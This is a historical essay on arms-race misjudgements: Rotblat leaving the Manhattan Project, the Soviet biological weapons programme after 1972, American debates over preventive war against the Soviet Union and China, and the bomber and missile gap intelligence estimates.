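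Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, left when the German threat disappeared. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that he had doubted from the start that his presence was justified, but stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he says that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he did not claim to remember the exact words. Towards the end of the year he heard that Germany had given up its bomb project, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

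Rotblat had also reasoned, without any intelligence reports, that if the Americans were taking this long with all their resources, Germany was unlikely to build a bomb first. Anyone at Los Alamos could have reasoned the same way. Pablo, a commenter on Belfield's essay, draws a separate lesson, that people who join a project because of a race become invested in it and are slow to leave when the race turns out not to exist.

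Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether the theory was right, and would wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that the majority had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide. Forty years later, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

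Szilárd stayed and tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 he and about seventy other scientists petitioned Truman not to use it unless Japan had first refused to surrender, and reminded him that they had begun the work as a defence against Germany. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month.

### Whether better intelligence would have changed the decision

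Belfield argues that the project rested on a mistake. He thinks the United States would not have made such an effort without scientists who believed in the race, and that these scientists mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. Wellerstein is more sympathetic to the people involved and thinks their fears were reasonable up to 1942, because the United States and Germany were in similar positions until then.

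The early steps are easy to defend. A few thousand dollars in 1939 and a serious study in 1941 were small commitments compared with the danger, and the research was the best way to learn whether anyone could build a bomb. The production decision of 1942 is harder to defend. Suppose a reliable spy had reported that July that Speer had turned down a crash programme. The report would have been correct, but Germany could have reversed a decision only a few weeks old, especially if it discovered how much the Americans were doing. Groves had far more evidence by early 1944 and still would not rely on it. The British also argued that no great power could do without the weapon. So better intelligence would probably not have stopped the project in 1942, though it might have made it smaller or slower, and some of the refugees who did essential work might have stayed away.

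Later evidence had so little effect partly because Roosevelt and his advisers had never made the programme's future depend on what they learned about Germany, or agreed on a point at which they would reconsider it. When the British reached their conclusion in 1943 and Goudsmit reached his in 1944, nobody was responsible for asking whether the programme should continue.

### The Soviet programme after 1969

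The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928, and the United States since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the American offensive programme. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years in front of reporters. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons altogether. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971. The two superpowers wrote the final text and removed Britain's proposals for a ban on research and for on-site inspections. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

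The Soviet leadership had just decided to violate the treaty it was signing. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), by Zilinskas, Leitenberg's co-author on the standard history of the programme, places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The new programme was to use genetic engineering to produce germs that could resist antibiotics, get past vaccines and escape detection.

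Much of the work went to a new organisation called Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director until he defected in 1992, told Congress that Biopreparat had about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities and made up more than half of the programme (Alibek 1999). According to Leitenberg, at least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year if war seemed near, and by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. The stockpile still consisted of older, unmodified strains.

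In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores. The wind carried them over six villages and part of the city, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Alibek told PBS's *Plague War* that American and British intelligence were already certain that a Soviet programme existed, but that some Western scientists did not believe it. He may be overstating the certainty. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, quotes their verdict that American intelligence in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value".

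### Whether Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating

Until 1969 the United States had a real and substantial biological weapons programme. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967 reviewed what was known of American work on chemical and biological weapons and ordered preparations to match it. The question is what Soviet officials believed after Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons.

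People who worked in the Soviet programme mostly say they were told that the American renunciation of biological weapons was a sham. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings claiming that the Americans were still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union must do the same. Some found this crude. A Los Angeles Times profile of Alibek (2007) reports that the Soviets assumed the American programme had continued after the ban. Alibek told NOVA that he knew the United States had declared its programme over but never knew whether his information was complete.

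Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and of the GRU, the military intelligence service, must have known from their raw reports that the Americans had stopped their offensive programme, but did not necessarily tell anyone below them. The GRU also habitually exaggerated American strength to help the armed forces get money. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found an American offensive programme between 1971 and 1992.

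The United States had helped encourage the belief. From about 1965, the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA only found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, just before the Soviet decision.

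Leitenberg and Zilinskas have not been consistent about how much the deception mattered. In their 2012 book, they wrote that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He noted that the Central Committee papers he had obtained never mention it. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, and officials writing fifteen years later had little reason to mention a double agent's reports from 1970. The papers that would settle the matter are still closed.

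The other explanation is that people inside the system wanted the programme for their own reasons. By the late 1960s it was stagnating, and some in the military command considered closing it, since nuclear weapons seemed to make it pointless. Soviet biology was also far behind, because Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist backed by Stalin and Khrushchev, had kept modern genetics out of Soviet science until 1964. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted and politically ambitious biochemist, wanted money to catch up. Zilinskas argues that he got it by "playing the military card", warning the leadership that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas is unsure the remark is genuine, but most of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov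 was the decisive figure, and several said he had no personal interest in germ warfare.

Ovchinnikov found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military side of the programme since the 1950s and needed a reason to keep it. Brezhnev left such matters to the Ministry of Defence. Soviet generals tended to assume that the American military was doing whatever American scientists could do. They had a point about capability, since the breakthroughs in genetic engineering came from American laboratories, but they were wrong about American intent.

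The weapons are hard to explain as an answer to American cheating. The bombers and bombs that the Soviet Union developed to deliver them could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. Because the weapons were secret, they also could not deter an enemy. Zilinskas recognises this and suggests that the General Staff valued surprise instead, because germs that no enemy had prepared for could give the Soviet Union an advantage after a nuclear war. That reasoning is even stronger if the United States really had ended its own biological weapons programme.

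Most likely, many people in the laboratories sincerely believed in an American programme, while those who pushed the expansion through wanted it anyway and found the belief useful. Belfield treats the Soviet case as a race begun at least partly by mistake, which gives the mistake more weight than the evidence supports. A false claim about a rival can still matter when the people making it do not fully believe it, because it makes their opponents' case much harder to argue.

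### Secrecy and the correction of errors

The United States had good reason to keep the Manhattan Project secret. Germany had decided against a crash programme partly because it thought nobody else would succeed, and evidence of the American project might have led it to reconsider. Captured German physicists were astonished by the bomb, which suggests that the secrecy worked. It was less effective against the Soviet Union, whose spies at Los Alamos helped it to test a bomb in 1949, sooner than most American officials had forecast.

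The same secrecy rules made it harder for people inside and outside the project to notice that its purpose had gone. Congress relied on Stimson's word for the state of the race. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file of accusations that he planned to take the secret to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that the main charges were invented, and the officer admitted the file was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. They agreed on a cover story about his wife, who was still in Poland. Rotblat was the only scientist who left because the project had lost its purpose, and the others never heard that reason from him.

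Soviet secrecy went much further. At first it protected a weapon whose value lay in surprise, but from 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, it also hid a breach of international law. At Vector, a Siberian institute that worked on viruses, only about 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was offensive. Zilinskas thinks that even in the General Staff, very few people knew an expansion was under discussion. Officers who considered germ weapons useless could not independently check intelligence reports about the Americans.

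The secrecy also continued after the fears it had encouraged had faded. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and the Politburo about the programme. Yet Gorbachev knew enough to stop it if he had been able to. Documents at the National Security Archive show that his foreign and defence ministers discussed how to conceal it, and that Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent him a memo on it in May 1990. Over the next fourteen months, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed him and his foreign minister about the programme as many as fifteen times, and he kept denying it.

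Openness did not automatically correct the Soviet belief either. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the former American germ warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, whose conversion into a cancer research centre had hardly begun. He complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could also say that the Americans had closed the military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies, which no visit to an army base could disprove.

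Alibek had nearly two decades of experience making biological weapons when he visited Fort Detrick in December 1991 as part of an exchange of inspections. The Independent reports that he traced his change of mind to an event on that trip. He defected the next year.

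## Preventive war considered and rejected: the United States, the Soviet Union and China, 1945–1964

The atomic bomb gave the United States a lead that most officials expected to shrink. In the next twenty years, officials discussed attacking two rivals before that happened, first the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949, and then China, which tested one in 1964. Presidents decided against war both times, so historians can compare what officials feared with what happened.

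### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

General Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and Truman thought it never would, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*. Groves had consulted the companies that built his own plants. An official at DuPont told him in May 1945 that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let machinery "pound itself to death". DuPont's president said a few days later that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the American one at Hanford, assuming they had the basic plans. A vice-president of Union Carbide thought a uranium separation plant would take them ten years or more.

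Houghton blames Groves's error on mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had. But the DuPont figure was fairly accurate, since Soviet spies did obtain plans and the first Soviet bomb came four years later. Groves seems to have taken more notice of the executives' contempt for Soviet industry than of their numbers. As late as 1948 he wrote that the Soviets could not build a bomb within a decade even with complete blueprints.

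The intelligence agencies expected a Soviet bomb sooner, but their forecasts were still too late. In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, which soon became the CIA's analysis office, predicted one between 1950 and 1953 and warned that such forecasts were "at best educated guesswork". *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that further work made the forecast more precise but less accurate. In July 1948 the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The office repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, it gave the mid-1953 date again in September, three days before Truman announced the test.

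The analysts treated the scarcity of Soviet uranium as a hard fact, because pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little ore, and the United States and Britain had secured most of the rich deposits elsewhere. But from December 1946 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, described a plant making extremely pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons of calcium a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Each month's shipments were enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal.

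In June 1947 the analysts recognised that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. They reasoned that known Soviet ore could not support such a project, and concluded that it was going badly. They could as easily have concluded from the amount of calcium that the Soviets had more ore than the analysts knew of. The Soviets were in fact already mining usable uranium in the Urals.

The Americans had wrongly believed that Germany had a bomb programme, and they now underestimated the Soviet one. In the summer of 1949, anyone in Washington who hoped to destroy the Soviet programme before it produced a weapon would have thought they probably had about four years left.

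### NSC-68 and the two hundred bombs

Officials became much more alarmed after the Soviet test. Truman ordered a review of national strategy, and in April 1950 a group led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, produced NSC-68, a National Security Council paper. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by the middle of 1950, 45 to 90 by the middle of 1952 and 200 by the middle of 1954. Planners assumed that 40 to 60 per cent would reach their targets, so 200 bombs meant about 100 explosions in the United States. NSC-68 therefore called the day the Soviets would have 200 bombs "a critical date", and 1954 became known as the "year of maximum danger".

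NSC-68 forecast Soviet intent as well as capability. It warned that once the Soviet leaders calculated that a surprise attack could cancel out the American advantage, they "might be tempted to strike swiftly and with stealth". It added that two large atomic forces might then be "an incitement to war" instead of a deterrent.

The CIA disagreed about intent, judging in an estimate dated 6 April 1950 that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviet leaders to attack. NSC-68 drew its stockpile figures from this estimate, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, but Nitze's group ignored its conclusion. All the military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the CIA's view, and on 9 June the agency gave it up under pressure in a revised estimate. The Korean War cannot explain this change, because the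 war began more than two weeks later.

The war did make later estimates more alarming. In November 1950 the agencies thought Soviet strength relative to the West would peak around 1952, and in December they would not rule out that Moscow had already decided on general war. They did not call a deliberate Soviet attack in 1952 unlikely until January of that year. Garthoff notes that estimates of Soviet capabilities for an attack were usually for a date eighteen months to two years ahead, and that this dangerous moment kept moving later.

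The estimates were also too high. Analysts credited the Soviet Union with 25 usable bombs in August 1950, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons, and by November they had raised their forecast for 1954 to 245. Garthoff thinks the agencies leaned towards the worst plausible case because an underestimate could bring disaster, whereas an overestimate seemed to lead only to extra precautions. They rarely considered that these precautions might cause the Soviets to arm faster. The same habits later led to larger errors about Soviet bombers and missiles.

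The office that misjudged the date of the Soviet bomb had been right about Soviet intentions. Steury quotes a CIA historian who found that the office most consistently reported in those years that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. This message was unpopular, and the government abolished the office in late 1950, citing its failure to predict the Soviet test. The office's mistake about the bomb may have made it easier to dismiss its judgment of Soviet intentions, although the two had little to do with each other.

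### The argument for war in 1950

Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet stockpile grew. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. Orvil Anderson, the general who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if someone gave him the order. The mathematician John von Neumann also favoured an early attack.

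According to NSC-68, supporters of preventive war argued that the Soviet Union was in effect already at war with the free world. Some added that democracies could mobilise fully only in the crisis of a war. NSC-68 called this "a powerful argument in the light of history", but gave two main reasons for rejecting war.

NSC-68 gave two reasons for rejecting preventive war. The first was that it probably would not work. American bombs could do the Soviet Union great damage but would not make it surrender, and the Soviet army could still occupy most of Europe and Asia. The United States would then face a long war that ruined the countries it was trying to protect. The second reason was moral and political. Many Americans, and even more Europeans, would doubt that a surprise attack was just, which would make it very hard to build a decent order afterwards. NSC-68 did allow for a pre-emptive attack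 if a Soviet attack was on its way or about to begin.

A government that expects its position to worsen will not necessarily go to war. In the two-period model of the commitment problem, the decision also depends on how much the government values fighting now. Nitze's group expected the American position to get much worse but put a low value on fighting now. Moltke also expected Germany's position to get much worse, but he did not put a low value on fighting now.

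Truman also rejected preventive war, calling it a weapon of dictators in a broadcast to the country on 1 September 1950. The State Department disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson.

NSC-68 recommended a different kind of preventive action, a rapid build-up of conventional and atomic forces, along with civil defence, higher taxes and more aid to allies. The United States was spending 6 to 7 per cent of its national product on the armed forces, compared with almost 14 per cent in the Soviet Union, and had a far larger economy. By arming quickly, it could delay the critical date. Truman had not approved the plan when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* suggests the plan might otherwise have been forgotten. Truman declared a national emergency that December, and by 1953 military spending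 had roughly tripled.

Eisenhower came closer to the argument for war than Truman had. In September 1953, a month after the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the cost of deterring them indefinitely became too great, the country might have to ask whether its duty to future generations was to start a war at the best moment. This is close to Powell's second route to war, in which a state fights to escape the expense of permanent deterrence.

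In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the idea of provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat, and Eisenhower rejected it. That June he asked senior officers what they would do after winning with a ruined and starving territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok. The basic security policy he approved in January 1955 ruled out both preventive war and acts meant to provoke one.

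### Kennedy and the Chinese programme

Mao Zedong ordered a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. By 1961 Kennedy was worried about it, and one of his advisers recalled that he saw a Chinese nuclear test as probably "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, describe what his officials considered doing about it.

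In January 1963 Kennedy's national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". The government had not yet thoroughly studied what a Chinese bomb would change. In April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to pressure China, from propaganda and sabotage to a naval blockade, air strikes on the nuclear plants, a South Korean invasion of the North and a single tactical nuclear weapon. But Curtis LeMay, a hawkish air force general, wrote in the covering memorandum that overt force was "unrealistic". China might retaliate, and even if it gave in and signed a test ban, it might not comply. The Chiefs thought pressure would be much more likely to work with Soviet help.

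Kennedy hoped to get that help, because the Soviet Union and China were quarrelling openly. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, without success. In July Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, with instructions to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that a nuclear China would become more restrained, since the countries that shouted loudest were the ones without the weapon.

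Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Bundy wrote in 1988 that it had all been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The declassified papers do not support his claim about planning. In the summer of 1963 the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan of conventional air attack, which they completed in December. The plan required so many flights that the Chiefs suggested considering nuclear weapons too. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, but doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. We do not know whether he would ever have ordered an attack.

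A raid on Baotou would have hit a uranium-processing plant rather than the plutonium reactor that American analysts believed was there. They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as those of the other nuclear powers had. It instead used uranium from the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which a State Department paper of 1964 called "incomplete and possibly incompleteable", although it had begun producing bomb-grade uranium in January of that year. Destroying Baotou would have done the programme some harm, because the plant there supplied an early stage of the enrichment process, but probably much less than the planners expected.

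### What a Chinese bomb would change

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, wrote that paper. He was wrong about Lanzhou, but his analysis of how China would behave with a bomb was much better. By October 1963 he had shortened a study of more than 200 pages to about 100 and won broad agreement from officials at State, Defense and the CIA.

American weapons could reach China, but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. He reasoned that China would therefore have to consider that any major aggression might bring an attack on its new weapons, so it was very unlikely to use them first unless someone seriously attacked the mainland. According to the excerpts in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), he thought even long-range missiles would not remove this imbalance. He expected China to continue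 its small border conflicts and support for revolutionaries. He worried more that China's neighbours might be frightened into accommodating it. He proposed reassuring them and keeping enough conventional forces in Asia that American promises did not depend on nuclear weapons.

In April 1964 he completed a second study, on whether to attack. It compared an American air strike, a Nationalist Chinese air strike, sabotage by agents inside China and a parachute drop of about 100 saboteurs from Taiwan. A successful attack would have removed an immediate reason for India, and perhaps Japan, to build a bomb. But the United States might not know where all the targets were, and China would probably rebuild underground, so an attack would gain only four or five years. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He thought the threat did not justify these risks, though he would keep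 the covert option in reserve in case China openly attacked a neighbour.

Some officials thought Johnson was too relaxed. Bundy felt that a summary of his work "defused the issue too much". Later that year George Rathjens, an arms control official, argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China, so even a small Chinese force could be a powerful deterrent. Rathjens also thought Johnson had given too little weight to the effect of a strike on other countries' nuclear plans.

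The Diplomat's title overstates the study's influence. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, liked the study, and Robert Komer, one of Bundy's staff, told Bundy that if China was going to be cautious, there was less reason to attack. But planning continued for months afterwards. President Lyndon Johnson received a short summary of the study in his evening reading in May 1964, but Burr and Richelson do not know whether he read or remembered it.

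### The decision of September 1964

Forecasts of the Chinese test were about as uncertain as those of the Soviet one. In early 1961 the air force thought China might test by the end of that year, according to a memorandum in Burr and Richelson (2001), *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. The CIA at first thought 1963 most likely, but by July 1963 it expected a test in 1964 or 1965. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, in China's western desert. CIA analysts agreed that the site could be ready in two months, but thought China would not have enough plutonium to test before the end of the year.

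Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, disagreed. He doubted that the Chinese would put up a tower without planning to use it soon. He also took seriously an agent's report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October. As with the Bitterfeld calcium, the CIA's analysts discounted direct evidence because it conflicted with an assumption about bomb material.

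On 15 September 1964 Bundy, Rusk, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and the CIA director John McCone agreed that letting China test would be better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the plants only if fighting broke out for some other reason, and they wanted to ask the Soviets once more about joint action. President Johnson approved their advice the same day. Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that a Chinese bomb would not matter to either of their countries.

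Johnson had several reasons to hold back. He was running for re-election as the peace candidate against Barry Goldwater, and he feared a wider war in Asia. That fear also limited what he did in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson cannot say how much the election mattered. China tested its bomb on 16 October. The day before, CIA scientists had accepted that a test could come at any time, though they still estimated six to eight months. Fallout showed that the bomb used uranium.

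### What followed, and how much of it was luck

China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and most governments reacted calmly. It did not use the bomb as cover for a campaign against its neighbours. It clashed with Soviet troops in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it had fought the United States in Korea and fought India in the Himalayas before it had nuclear weapons. Burr and Richelson conclude that the CIA and State Department officials who expected China to be cautious were far more accurate than Kennedy and Bundy. Richard Nixon visited Beijing within eight years of the test, and Burr and Richelson think the bomb may have brought the United States and China together sooner.

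The fear of proliferation was better founded. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, although Japan never did. India had motives besides China's bomb, and a strike that delayed China by four or five years might only have delayed India as well. Still, Rathjens was right that proliferation was a real disadvantage of leaving the Chinese programme alone.

Fears about Chinese missiles were exaggerated. In the spring of 1965, naval intelligence thought China would be able to fire nuclear missiles at American territory from a submarine within a few years. Nitze, by then secretary of the navy, and his officers proposed sinking the first such submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the 1980s.

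A critic could say that war was avoided by luck. Suppose the alarmed officials put the chance of war between China and the United States within ten years of the test at 50 per cent, and Robert Johnson put it at 5 per cent. Ten years of peace would be about twice as likely if Johnson was right (95 per cent against 50), which makes it useful but hardly conclusive evidence for his view. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a stronger reason to suspect luck in the Soviet case, because Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

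The critic could also argue that the American build-up prevented an attack. This does not undermine Johnson's forecast about China, which assumed that the United States would stay much stronger. But it is a serious objection in the Soviet case, since Nitze's group could say that nothing happened in 1954 because the country had taken its advice. The Soviet stockpile was smaller than the group feared, and the CIA had judged an attack unlikely even if the Soviet Union had 200 bombs, but this evidence does not show how Soviet leaders would have treated a weaker United States.

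Whether restraint was wise also depends on luck, because a later war would have been so much worse. If a war in the 1960s would have done ten times the harm of one in 1950, waiting was the better choice only if the chance of the later war was below one in ten. Few people who lived through the Cuban crisis would have been confident of that. But the calculation assumes that a war in 1950 would have ended the danger, and NSC-68 gave good reasons to think it would not. The Soviet Union would probably have survived, occupied much of Europe and still known how to build a bomb. A successful strike on China would have delayed its bomb by four or five years, after which the United States would have faced a nuclear China that it had already attacked.

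## The bomber gap, the missile gap and the errors that followed

NSC-68's year of maximum danger, 1954, passed without an attack. American intelligence agencies then twice forecast that the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States, first in heavy bombers and later in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). These supposed shortfalls became famous as the bomber gap and the missile gap, but neither existed. In the 1960s the same agencies made the opposite mistake, forecasting far fewer missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build.

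Historians can check both errors because the US government has declassified many National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the intelligence agencies' agreed written judgements. The table compares some NIE forecasts with what the Soviet Union fielded, using mostly Garthoff's figures.

| Date of forecast | Weapon | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | Heavy bombers | 700–800 | Never more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers |
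| 1954–57 | Medium bombers | About 700 by 1958 | More than twice as many by 1960 |
| December 1957 | ICBM launchers | 100 by mid-1959, up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| 1960 | Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 250 by mid-1961, then no growth | 709 in mid-1964 |
| August 1960 | ICBM launchers | By mid-1963: Army and Navy 200, CIA 400, Air Force 700 | No more than 209 |
| June 1961 | ICBM launchers | Air Force: up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | About 209 |
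| October 1964 | ICBM launchers | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | ICBM launchers | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s, US intelligence agencies had few facts about Soviet aircraft production. They estimated how many bombers Soviet commanders would want and assumed that Soviet industry would build that many. The Air Force made the projections, and the CIA at first accepted them.

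The agencies also expected the Soviets to build a large fleet of tankers, because Soviet bombers would have trouble reaching the United States without refuelling in flight. In 1954 they forecast 850 tankers by 1959, although the Soviet air force had no experience of aerial refuelling. It eventually acquired about 70. The forecast was another case of mirror-imaging, since American planners would have given such a fleet high priority.

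From 1956, the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, photographed Soviet territory. CIA analysts used its pictures of aircraft factories to work out what they could produce, and by 1958 the bomber gap had disappeared from the estimates.

The agencies overestimated the Soviet weapons that could hit the United States, but they underestimated those that threatened its allies in Europe and Asia, first medium bombers and later medium-range missiles. Garthoff explains that American analysts regarded these regions as peripheral, whereas Soviet leaders saw NATO forces and American nuclear bases close to their borders.

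### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

Until March 1957 the agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The agencies then moved their estimate up to 1958 or 1959 and forecast hundreds of missiles soon afterwards, which Garthoff calls a somewhat panicked reaction.

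A panel of outside experts was already at work on a study of fallout shelters. The government had asked for the study in April 1957, and more than ninety people took part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the panel. H. Rowan Gaither, who also chaired the board of the RAND research organisation, led the panel until he fell ill and Robert Sprague took over. In a 1986 interview kept by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Sprague recalled that the panel looked beyond shelters because probably nobody would attack if the American bomber force was well protected.

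The panel delivered its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, on 7 November 1957, and Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted it in 1976. The panel warned that the Soviet threat "may become critical in 1959 or early 1960". It wanted the first American ICBM force to have 600 missiles instead of 80. Its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and air defences, missile defences and shelters would cost another $25 billion. The annual defence budget was then $38 billion.

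Parts of this advice depended much less on the forecast than others did. The panel wanted the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, to keep perhaps 500 aircraft ready to take off at short notice and spread them over more bases. Soviet bombers could already threaten the command's bases, so these measures made sense even if Soviet missiles came late. The case for 600 ICBMs was weaker because the panel justified them as a match for an early Soviet missile force.

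The panel's treatment of Soviet intent was weaker still. It said it had found no evidence to refute the conclusion that the Soviet Union was expansionist and was arming beyond the needs of defence. But failing to refute a claim is different from supporting it, especially when the panel itself complained elsewhere of "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities.

Eisenhower did not endorse the Gaither report. He raised defence spending slightly, and the National Security Council asked for more studies. Kennedy later obtained money for many of the weapons the committee recommended, but not for a large shelter programme. War Room, a publication of the US Army War College, calls the Gaither committee the epitome of worst-case planning and defends such planning as necessary, because the Defense Department exists largely to reduce risk. That is a fair reason to study the worst case, but not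 to treat it as the forecast.

### Why the agencies disagreed

In August 1960 the agencies completed *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a National Intelligence Estimate that the State Department has since published. They admitted they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was making ICBMs and could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test ranges. They tried to calculate how many missiles the Soviets would need to cripple the American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be useful.

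In the end they drew up three illustrative Soviet programmes, and each agency chose the one it found most plausible. For mid-1963, the director of the CIA chose 400 launchers, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The State Department and the Joint Staff were between the CIA and the Air Force. For mid-1961, less than a year away, the CIA's figure was 150, the Air Force's 200 and the Army and Navy's 50, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Soviets had four, so even the Army and Navy's estimate, the closest, was about twelve times the actual number.

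The Army's intelligence chief dissented over method. He argued that much of the evidence was negative, since nobody had found the launch sites or troop training that a large force would require. He thought the other agencies' estimates were too high because they had set this evidence aside as insufficient.

The more thorough a search is, the more weight its failure to find anything deserves. Suppose a large programme would need 20 launch complexes and a small one only 2. If photographs cover a tenth of the likely areas, they would miss all 20 complexes about 12 per cent of the time and both of the 2 about 81 per cent of the time. Finding nothing is then nearly seven times as likely if the programme is small. If the photographs cover half the areas, they would miss all 20 only about one time in a million, but both of the 2 a quarter of the time. These figures assume that the sites are scattered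 independently and that analysts would recognise one, which was doubtful in 1960. Even so, the Army was right that finding nothing should have lowered the estimate somewhat.

A long pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958 and 1959 was just as ambiguous. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had unsolved problems. The Air Force thought the Soviets had finished testing and were rapidly deploying it. The pause was consistent with both theories, and each agency interpreted it to fit what it already believed about Soviet aims. The Air Force believed that Soviet leaders wanted enough superiority to impose their will on the United States or destroy it as a world power. The agreed text described a force meant mainly for deterrence, or for striking first if war seemed unavoidable.

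Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged other countries to believe that he had far more ICBMs than he did. The bluff hid his weakness for a time, but it also gave Americans a reason to build more missiles.

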